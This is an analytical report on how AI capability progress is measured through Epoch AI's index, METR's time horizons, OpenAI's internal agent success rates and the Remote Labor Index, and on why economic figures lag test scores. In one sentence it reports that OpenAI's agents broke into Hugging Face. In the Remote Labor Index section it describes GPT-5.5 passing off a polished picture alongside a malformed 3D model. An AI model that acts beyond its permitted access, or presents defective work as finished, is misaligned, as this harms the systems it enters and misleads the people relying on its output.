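According to Epoch AI, the public index now draws on 41 benchmarks. It rescales the original scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5, released almost fourteen months later, gets 150. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, one point equals about 26 days of progress at the frontier.

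A point on the ECI has no fixed meaning in terms of tasks. Epoch AI says the values are meaningless by themselves and only comparisons between models matter. When the index was new, a five-point gain was associated with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. A single ECI value can also correspond to very different results on different tests. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142 solves 78 per cent of the mock AIME problems but only 19 per cent of FrontierMath, a much harder set of mathematics questions.

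### Which choices matter

The anchors at 130 and 150 are arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Other anchors would change the scores and yearly gains, but not the ratio between two rates of progress.

The choice of benchmarks matters far more. Ho and colleagues expect that their set leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and they point out that benchmarks often lack realism and cover only part of economically valuable work. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty would also about double the weight the method gives its questions. Developers can also tune models to particular tests, which would inflate those models' scores.

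Treating capability as a single number is another simplification, but it works fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the fitted values explain on average 81 per cent of the variation in scores. The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second dimension in the same data and named it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. A specialist who cares about one of these skills may see much faster or slower progress than the index suggests.

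The scores also change after publication, because each new result alters the whole fit. In the data that Epoch AI used for its first study of acceleration, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. By September 2026 the order had reversed, with GPT-5.2 at 153.3 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1. Differences of a point or two between models are too small to support any conclusion, but a trend of 14 points a year over two years is much larger than these revisions.

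### The series up to November 2026

The yearly rates of 6 and 14 points are the slopes of two straight lines that Epoch AI fits to the scores of models that set a record on release. The 6-point line covers models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and the 14-point line covers reasoning models since September 2024. Epoch AI last updated these lines with data from 1 September 2026 and extended them to the end of the year, with a range that should contain the next record-setting score nine times out of ten.

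At that point, someone could again have used the series to claim that progress had plateaued. Claude Fable 5 had set the record of 162.5 on 9 June, and no model in the data had beaten it since, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By late August the trend line had reached 165, about two and a half points above the record.

The autumn models more than made up the difference. On 11 November, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A week later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record. The extended trend line gives 168 for that week, with a range from about 164 to 174. The new record was at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the line.

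From June to November the record rose at a yearly pace of about 27 points, nearly double the average since 2024. That figure overstates the autumn's progress, because it starts from a score close to the trend and ends at one far above it. The November scores also come from a later fit of the index. A few months of data can establish little, since the frontier looked slow in August and very fast in November, and the earlier trend had allowed for both.

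### Whether progress has sped up

In its first study of acceleration, Epoch AI looked for a single point at which the trend line became steeper and dated it to April 2024. Epoch AI estimates that scores rose about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year after it.

Two things weaken that result. First, the slower period rests partly on models from 2021 and 2022, for which few comparable scores exist. GPT-3.5's estimate in that data ranged from 104 to 122, a range equal to more than two years of progress at the earlier pace. Second, when Ho and colleagues ran the method on simulated data in which progress never changed speed, it falsely detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. In the real data, the pace increased 1.95 times, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate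 further.

In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI ran a more demanding test. For each of four measures of capability, it tried eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later data and measured the error over the next six months, so a curve that only fits the past would do badly.

An accelerating trend clearly fitted the data better than a single straight line on three measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index made only of mathematics tests. The best fit overall was two straight lines, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Epoch AI also checked that the result did not come from companies releasing models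 more often.

The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions, though it had only about a year of earlier results for comparison. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. The acceleration may be weaker in other kinds of work.

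The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 raised both the level of scores and the pace of progress. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models started nearly five points above its older line in September of that year. If this had only been a jump, progress would have continued at the old pace from the higher level, and the record would have been about 148 in June 2026 instead of 162.5.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

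The newest evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff worked for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that capability on well-specified tasks has probably been improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The news agency AP (2026) reported the result more broadly, saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

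The published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI. A reference entry titled *Epoch AI* describes it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, and notes that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. METR's estimates from it vary a good deal:

| What METR calculated | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
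|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The range of estimates across methods matters as much as the confidence interval, which covers only the uncertainty within METR's preferred analysis. Some defensible alternatives reduce the estimated acceleration to almost zero.

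One objection is that capability jumped only once, with Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls this a valid reading of the data from public models alone. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR answers with results from Anthropic's unreleased models, which continue the steeper climb after Mythos and raise the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks these results rule out a single jump. They are hard to reconcile with one, but they cover only a few months, and outsiders cannot rerun the tests.

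The figure is also in doubt because it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was and put the true figure nearer to 1.4. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case the series with only Anthropic's models is the better guide. There isn't enough published evidence to tell which explanation is right. For someone asking about AI progress in general, 1.4 is the safer figure, because Anthropic could double its pace partly by adopting methods that OpenAI had started using a year earlier.

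Public scores allow a rough check on the figure for Anthropic. On Epoch AI's index, the company's best model rose from 126.5 in February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) to 146.9 in September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5), or about 13 points a year. From then until Fable 5.2, which scored 174, the pace was about 24 points a year, 1.9 times as fast. If the second period ends with Fable 5 in June 2026 instead, the pace was 1.7 times as fast. These estimates use only the first and last model in each period, so a different choice of models would change them. But they do show that the acceleration METR found also appears outside Anthropic's private benchmarks.

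METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. Cotra nevertheless regards the report as the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years.

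The redactions go well beyond that point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that material had been redacted. The redacted material may make a stronger case than the published figures do, but METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain uncertain how to read it.

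## How long are the tasks that AI can finish, in tests and in real work?

Unlike Epoch AI's index, METR's time horizon has a familiar unit, an hour of a skilled person's work. This has made METR's chart one of the most widely shared in the debate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Engineers and businesspeople post it as evidence that AI may soon replace much office work. An hour on the chart means something narrower than an hour of office work in general, and in late 2026 figures from inside OpenAI and Google made it possible to compare the chart with real work.

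### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original set had 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a three-second task, the model picks out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task involves a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one involves making a trading program run 30 times faster.
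2. Time skilled people on them. METR gathered more than 800 attempts, 2,529 hours of work in all, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one success in an hour and another in four hours make a two-hour task.
3. Run each model on the same tasks about eight times, with software that lets it use tools, and mark every run as a success or a failure.
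4. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. Read off the lengths at which the curve passes through 50 and 80 per cent.

The curve has this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log of horizon − log of task length)))

This is the same S-curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, with the logarithm of the horizon replacing capability and the logarithm of human time replacing difficulty. Measuring difficulty by how long people take, instead of by the models' own scores, gives a result in units of time, but it assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This assumption held fairly well on the original tasks, where human time accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in models' average success.

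An AI model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so its time horizon is not a limit on what it can finish. METR put GPT-5's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at 137 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 80 per cent horizon as 25 minutes. On a curve through those two points, the success rate falls to 20 per cent only at about 12.5 hours. GPT-5 therefore failed at some tasks that take a person under half an hour and could occasionally finish one that takes more than a working day.

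### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to around 110 minutes for o3. Over that period it doubled every 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. o3 was already above the trend line. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point.

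METR has changed its tasks twice since then. Most of the tasks behind the first calculation had taken people eight hours or less, which was too short for the newest models (METR, 2026). The January 2026 revision added longer tasks and showed faster growth. Before the next update, the chart showed a doubling time of four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That update came in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

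To turn a doubling time into growth per year, divide twelve months by it and raise 2 to the result:

| Period or publication | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 alone | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's chart before November 2026 | about 4 months | 8-fold |
| Update of November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

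Small differences in the first column soon lead to very large differences in the time horizon. In two years, a two-hour horizon would grow to about 22 hours at the oldest rate and about 200 hours, or five working weeks, at the newest.

However, the same proportional increase in the horizon can require a small or a large gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Outside that range, difficulty rose about as METR assumes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

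GPT-4's horizon of about five and a half minutes was inside the flat stretch, so part of the 25-fold gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came easily. But the flat stretch cannot explain the rapid growth since GPT-5, because every record since then has been far above half an hour.

### Why the required reliability matters

A programmer who can test code in seconds may be happy with an AI tool that works half the time, but someone who would need a day to find a hidden mistake needs a much more reliable one. AI reaches that level of reliability only on much shorter tasks.

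The simplest way to see this is to suppose that a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. If it completes ten-hour tasks half the time, it completes twenty-hour tasks a quarter of the time, and in general:

chance of success = 0.5^(task length / horizon)

Setting the left side to 0.8 gives a task length of 0.32 times the horizon, because log 0.8 divided by log 0.5 is 0.32. For a model with a 10-hour horizon at 50 per cent, the lengths are as follows:

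| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes |

On this assumption, GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon should have been 44 minutes. METR measured 25 minutes, so the two horizons differed by a factor of 5.5 instead of three. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap across their models, with 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizons.

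The extra gap arises because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. GPT-5, for example, always completed some tasks near its horizon and always failed others. If a model can't do some short tasks at all, its average success rate reaches 80 per cent only on very short ones. A user who can recognise in advance the tasks a model can't do will get better results than the 80 per cent figure suggests.

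The required reliability has much less effect on the growth rate. In the original data, the 80 per cent horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50 per cent horizon every 207. If the gap between the two horizons is as large as GPT-5's, it takes about two and a half doublings to get from a model that finishes a task half the time to one that finishes it 80 per cent of the time. That is 17 months at the old pace and 9 at the newest.

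METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, although many uses would need that level of reliability. Estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. METR expects the 99 per cent horizon to follow a similar trend, but it is inferring this from the two levels it can measure.

### Criticisms of the chart, and METR's answers

METR's measurements become less reliable as models improve, because finding the length at which a model starts to fail requires tasks that it fails, and there are few very long ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, but does not take the 12 literally. METR's own page warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used until the spring of 2026,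 so the 16 hours it published for Claude Mythos was at the limit of what those tasks could reliably measure. METR has responded by adding longer tasks, but the full title of the November update still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

Kwa and colleagues respond that the trend is more reliable than any one model's estimated horizon. If METR's tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's estimated horizon will be too long, but the ratio between two models' horizons will change little.

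The human times are also uncertain. In the first study, METR had no successful human timing for 21 of the tasks and relied on researchers' estimates. Cotra notes that such estimates are more common among the long tasks. The actual timings come from few people. On the two sets with longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, and METR left the failures out of its averages. Someone who gave up would probably have needed longer than those who finished, so ignoring failures makes tasks look shorter than they are.

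*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much these uncertainties affect the final figures. Counting the failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

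ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the times for the long tasks would be too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

A larger problem is that the people METR timed had the same instructions as the models and no experience of the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried real tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models did as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. Using the maintainers' times, GPT-5's 137 minutes would fall to between 8 and 27 minutes.

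METR acknowledges that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. It suggests reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. The chart is therefore a fair guide to whether AI can do a self-contained job that could be given to an outsider. Most salaried work is different, because the employee already knows the code, the customers and recent decisions.

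The tasks are almost all software tasks. METR acknowledges that horizons across all economically valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a horizon of hours in programming may have one of minutes or less elsewhere. When METR later studied other domains, it found similar exponential growth from different starting points.

The test tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working or whether resources are limited. At equal length, models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones. METR later found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. The November 2026 update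 therefore includes more open-ended tasks, and models were still weaker on work that called for judgement.

Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from public projects. On these problems, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, twice as fast as on METR's own tasks over a similar period. The researchers suspect that the time estimates for the easier problems were too low, which would exaggerate the growth. So the doubling time changes little when METR's tasks are reanalyzed, but it can change substantially with a different set of tasks.

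### Success rates inside OpenAI

Everything so far concerns tasks that somebody wrote for a test. In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents, which are models that carry out work in many steps, finish the tasks its own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the rates of success without human help. In the last two rows of this table, METR's type of curve runs through the two success rates, placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric middles of their bands:

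| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied horizons are rough because they are based on only two success rates per month. The 80 per cent horizons are especially rough because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two bands. Even so, the 50 per cent horizon for OpenAI's newer agents on real research work in October 2026 is almost exactly what METR measured for GPT-5 on test tasks in August 2025.

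Success rates differ widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Two researchers in the same company who do different work could therefore reasonably disagree about whether agents can work alone.

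OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company produced an earlier version of these success rates. An AI system reads the records of each session and judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is unclear. The length of a task is an estimate of how long a person would take, not a measured time. OpenAI revised the method for the November comparison, so some of these details may not apply to it, but the figures in both reports are OpenAI's estimates about its own products.

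The rates without human help also understate what agents contribute. The September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so those tasks would not count towards the 35 per cent. In METR's tests nobody steps in, so a model that has gone wrong may recover by itself, whereas a researcher who sees an agent going wrong will often correct it at once.

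OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) concludes that stronger models and better choices about delegation could both explain the rise. Such choices can raise the success rate considerably even if the models don't change. If agents spent half their time on monitoring and half on inference code, their average success rate would be 52 per cent, and a shift to 60 and 40 would raise it to 57. But raising the rate from 23 to 46 per cent this way would require moving more than two-fifths of all the work from the kind agents do badly to the kind they do well. It is hard to believe that such a shift explains the whole rise, though researchers may also have learned to pick easier tasks of each kind.

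They may also have delegated harder tasks over time. In September OpenAI reported that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level work as the year went on. If the tasks within each band were also getting harder, the true improvement was larger than the doubling from 23 to 46 per cent.

### Naam's comparison

Three days after OpenAI's November report, the writer Ramez Naam cited it in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts that extend it badly overstate what AI can do. According to Naam, predicted horizons are 33 times as long as those observed inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Naam says the gap is growing because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

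Each ratio is a predicted time horizon divided by an observed one, both at 80 per cent success. The prediction converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the time horizon that METR would presumably measure. The observed horizon comes from company data, which in Google's case is the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's description of the model and its test results. The ratios of 33 and 41 use predictions for the models that produced the internal data. The ratios are 111 and 114 when the predictions come from *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress.

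Naam also makes the comparison for the best model available on 1 September 2026, which has a predicted horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes that the company's two bands imply, so the observed horizons in the comparison look sound.

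The predicted side is more doubtful. METR's measurements were already unreliable above 16 hours at 50 per cent success, so nothing METR had measured by the spring could confirm an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. Cruder methods that start from METR's published figures give much shorter ones:

| Way of estimating the best 80% horizon around 1 September 2026 | Result | Multiple of OpenAI's 12 minutes |
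|---|---|---|
| Naam's conversion from the capability index | 26.7 hours | 133 |
| GPT-5's 25 minutes, doubled every 3.6 months | 4.9 hours | 24 |
| Mythos's 16 hours at 50%, divided by four to six | 2.7 to 4 hours | 13 to 20 |
| GPT-5's 25 minutes, doubled for every five index points | 2.4 hours | 12 |

The last row assumes that the two measures are still related as they were when the index was new, though horizons may have grown faster since then than that relation implies. Even so, the first row is more than five times higher than any other. Much of the largest ratio therefore comes from the conversion and is weak evidence about METR's measurements. The ratio of 33 is less affected, since it corresponds to a predicted horizon of six or seven hours if the internal figure behind it is also about 12 minutes. Every row still shows a gap of at least tenfold.

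Naam also considers the objection that Anthropic, which has published less detailed data, might be far ahead. This can explain very little of the 33-fold gap. Anthropic would need a lead of five doublings, or a year and a half at the newest pace, but OpenAI's best public model was roughly level with Anthropic's on the index in November.

A better objection is that some real requests are impossible to complete as given, for example because the instructions contradict each other or the agent lacks permission to open a file. METR tries to remove such tasks from its tests. Suppose that 15 per cent of the requests inside a company are impossible. To succeed at 80 per cent of all requests, an agent must then complete 94 per cent of the possible ones. If the chance of failure per minute is constant, this makes the agent's 80 per cent horizon 3.7 times shorter, but its 50 per cent horizon only 1.3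 times shorter. If more than a fifth of requests are impossible, no agent can reach 80 per cent, however short the tasks are.

Nobody outside the companies knows the true share, but the example shows that a few hopeless requests distort the comparison most at the 80 per cent level, which is the level Naam chose.

### Level and growth

Most of the gap is in the level, and its size is not very surprising given what METR had already conceded. METR counts the hours a newcomer to the project would need. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, which its description does not make clear, that difference alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Combined with the effect of 15 per cent of requests being impossible, the factor would be between 18 and 66, a range that includes both 33 and 41. Messier work would widen the gap further.

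The gap still matters, even with an explanation of this kind. Naam is right that a horizon of many hours on METR's chart doesn't mean an agent can do that many hours of an employee's job unsupervised. Inside two leading AI companies, the horizon at 80 per cent reliability was around ten minutes of a person's work. Agents should do unusually well there, since the work is largely programming and the users are experts.

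The evidence on growth is more evenly balanced. At 50 per cent success, the implied horizon inside OpenAI rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months, doubling every five months. That is slower than METR's newest figure of 3.6 months but faster than the original study's seven months, so real work at OpenAI shows no sign of a plateau. Anthropic's figures, which use a different measure, also point to rapid growth. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request under supervision. The figures rely partly on Claude's own ratings.

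At 80 per cent success, the result is much closer to Naam's. The implied horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October, because agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. In METR's tests, by contrast, both horizons doubled at the same rate. Naam's window from June to October includes the security restrictions that OpenAI imposed in July, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. These restrictions may have kept agents from finishing some tasks.

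If the slow growth at 80 per cent is real, it could have two causes. Agents may still make careless mistakes on easy work, in which case reliability is improving much more slowly than it appears on the 50 per cent chart. Or some of the requests may be impossible, which would limit the success rate and flatten the 80 per cent curve even as agents got better at everything else. Success rates on very short tasks could show which explanation is right, because careless mistakes become rarer as tasks get shorter, while impossible requests lower the success rate even on tasks that take a person one minute.

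## Why do economic figures move more slowly than test scores?

If AI agents can finish more work each year, company accounts and national statistics should eventually show it. So far, spending on AI and agents' success on paid freelance projects have risen steeply. The share of businesses that use AI has risen gradually, and the share of companies that see any effect on profit has not risen.

### What each series counts

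A quarter of businesses tell the US Census Bureau that they use AI, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), as do more than 60 per cent of those in computing and publishing. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 per cent.

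All three surveys measure how widely AI has spread, but they capture little of what changes among people who already use it. Someone who used to ask a chatbot for synonyms every day and now hands it whole reports counts towards Gallup's 16 per cent in both cases. If AI's contribution to a company's profit grows from 1 to 10 per cent, McKinsey's figure does not change.

AI companies' revenue does reflect heavier use by existing customers. When Anthropic raised money in September 2025, it announced that its annualised revenue had grown from about $1 billion to more than $5 billion in eight months. The share of businesses using AI can't rise fivefold from a quarter, because it can't exceed 100 per cent. But revenue measures what customers spend, including on failed experiments, rather than what they gain. It can also understate growth in use when prices fall. Digital Matters' *Claude Fable 5.2*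 (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 costs 20 per cent less per unit of text than Fable 5.1, so customers would have to buy 25 per cent more text for Anthropic to earn the same amount.

Profit is also a poor measure of AI's benefits. If every translation agency halves its costs by using the same model, competition will push prices down, and customers will get most of the gain.

National productivity figures move even more slowly. If the 16 per cent of employees who use AI daily each got 10 per cent more done, output per worker would rise by 1.6 per cent. Spread over four years, that is 0.4 percentage points a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

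### Projects that clients had paid for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test built from real commissions. Its 240 projects came from experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and include architectural plans, animations, sound editing and web applications (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). Half the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200.

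An agent gets the client's brief and files and must return a finished product. Trained reviewers compare it with what the freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate:

| Date | Best agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
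| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November result comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published when the model was released. Fable 5.1, released only ten weeks before Fable 5.2, scored 17.9 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out this jump as a large and important gain, while some other benchmarks barely moved.

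Progress was steadier in log-odds than in percentage points. The score rose 13 points in about the first eight months and 25 in the next four, but the monthly gain in log-odds rose only from about 0.25 to 0.33.

Changes in the test conditions explain part of the early rise. At launch, an agent could spend up to $30 on each project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and a second agent criticised each draft until it approved the work or the money ran out. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had the same kind of help and scored only 8.3 and 6.3 per cent, so the choice of model still made a large difference.

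The index measures agents' ability to do paid work, but no one gained or lost a contract because of it. It leaves out physical work, projects that need contact with the client, and projects whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, cites an estimate that only about 35 per cent of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely.

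Agents also fall well short of professionals on other tests of whole jobs. The best agent on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* passes 45.9 per cent of the 122 public tasks, which come from 55 branches of industry. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

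### A job with ten steps

Suppose a job has ten steps and a mistake in any one of them ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time gets the whole job right about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). At 99 per cent per step, it gets the whole job right about 90 per cent of the time.

Whether that is useful depends on the cost of checking. Say the job takes a person ten hours, and checking the agent's version takes five. If the agent has failed, the person throws its work away and does the job from scratch. The expected human time is then 5 + 10 × (1 − chance of success):

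| Success per step | Success on the whole job | Expected human time if the agent tries first |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 14.7 hours |
| 80% | 11% | 13.9 hours |
| 90% | 35% | 11.5 hours |
| 95% | 60% | 9.0 hours |
| 99% | 90% | 6.0 hours |

Without the agent the job takes ten hours, so delegating it starts to save time when the agent's success rate reaches about 93 per cent per step. Improving from 70 to 90 per cent therefore saves this person no time, while the next nine points, to 99 per cent, save four hours. A benchmark that scored the steps separately would show a larger gain from the first improvement, when nobody had a reason to use the agent.

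Delegating a job to an agent saves time when the agent's success rate is higher than the time it takes to check the work divided by the time the job takes a person. Programmers with quick automatic tests can therefore use less reliable agents than most people can.

If every project in the Remote Labor Index had ten such steps, the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent would correspond to an increase in the success rate on each step from 69 to 92 per cent. In real projects, agents notice some of their own mistakes, and a client can often use part of a failed draft, so the benefit arrives earlier and more gradually than in the table. Agents also become useful in different jobs at different times, so a national total can rise smoothly even if each occupation changes suddenly.

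Costs follow a similar pattern. With a limit of $150 per attempt and a success rate of 15.8 per cent, Fable 5 could use up to about $950 of computing per acceptable result, several times the median price of $200. The actual cost was lower because most projects finished under the limit. At a success rate of 41.3 per cent, the maximum would fall to about $360. Clients who could pick out the projects that suit an agent would pay much less, but they would still have to check the results.

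Checking work is hard for machines too. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them, and tuned it until its verdicts on earlier models' work matched those of human reviewers. On newer models, it was more lenient than the reviewers. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 per cent for people, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3 per cent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom alongside a crude and malformed 3D model. Catching this requires opening the 3D model in the right software and inspecting it. A client who lacks that skill would have to pay someone who has it, which reduces the saving from using AI.

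### Missing information, fixed steps and old routines

Email shows how a capable model can still fail at a simple job. Ho asked in 2025 why people still wrote their own emails when models could produce a plausible one in seconds, and went through several messages that had needed a reply. One followed up on an earlier conversation about a project, and another asked for feedback on a piece of work. The model had no record of the conversation or of Ho's opinion of the work. Connecting a model to a calendar is easy, but giving it this other information might mean recording people's conversations, which raises privacy problems. A better model does not solve this by itself, although one that asks good questions would need less information in advance.

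AI agents still fail at some steps even in work that suits computers. Transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game are quick for a skilled person, but agents in the Remote Labor Index could not do them reliably. Within the index, the time a project took a human did not predict whether an agent would succeed. Employers therefore can't use task length to decide what to delegate, and have to test which tasks an agent can do.

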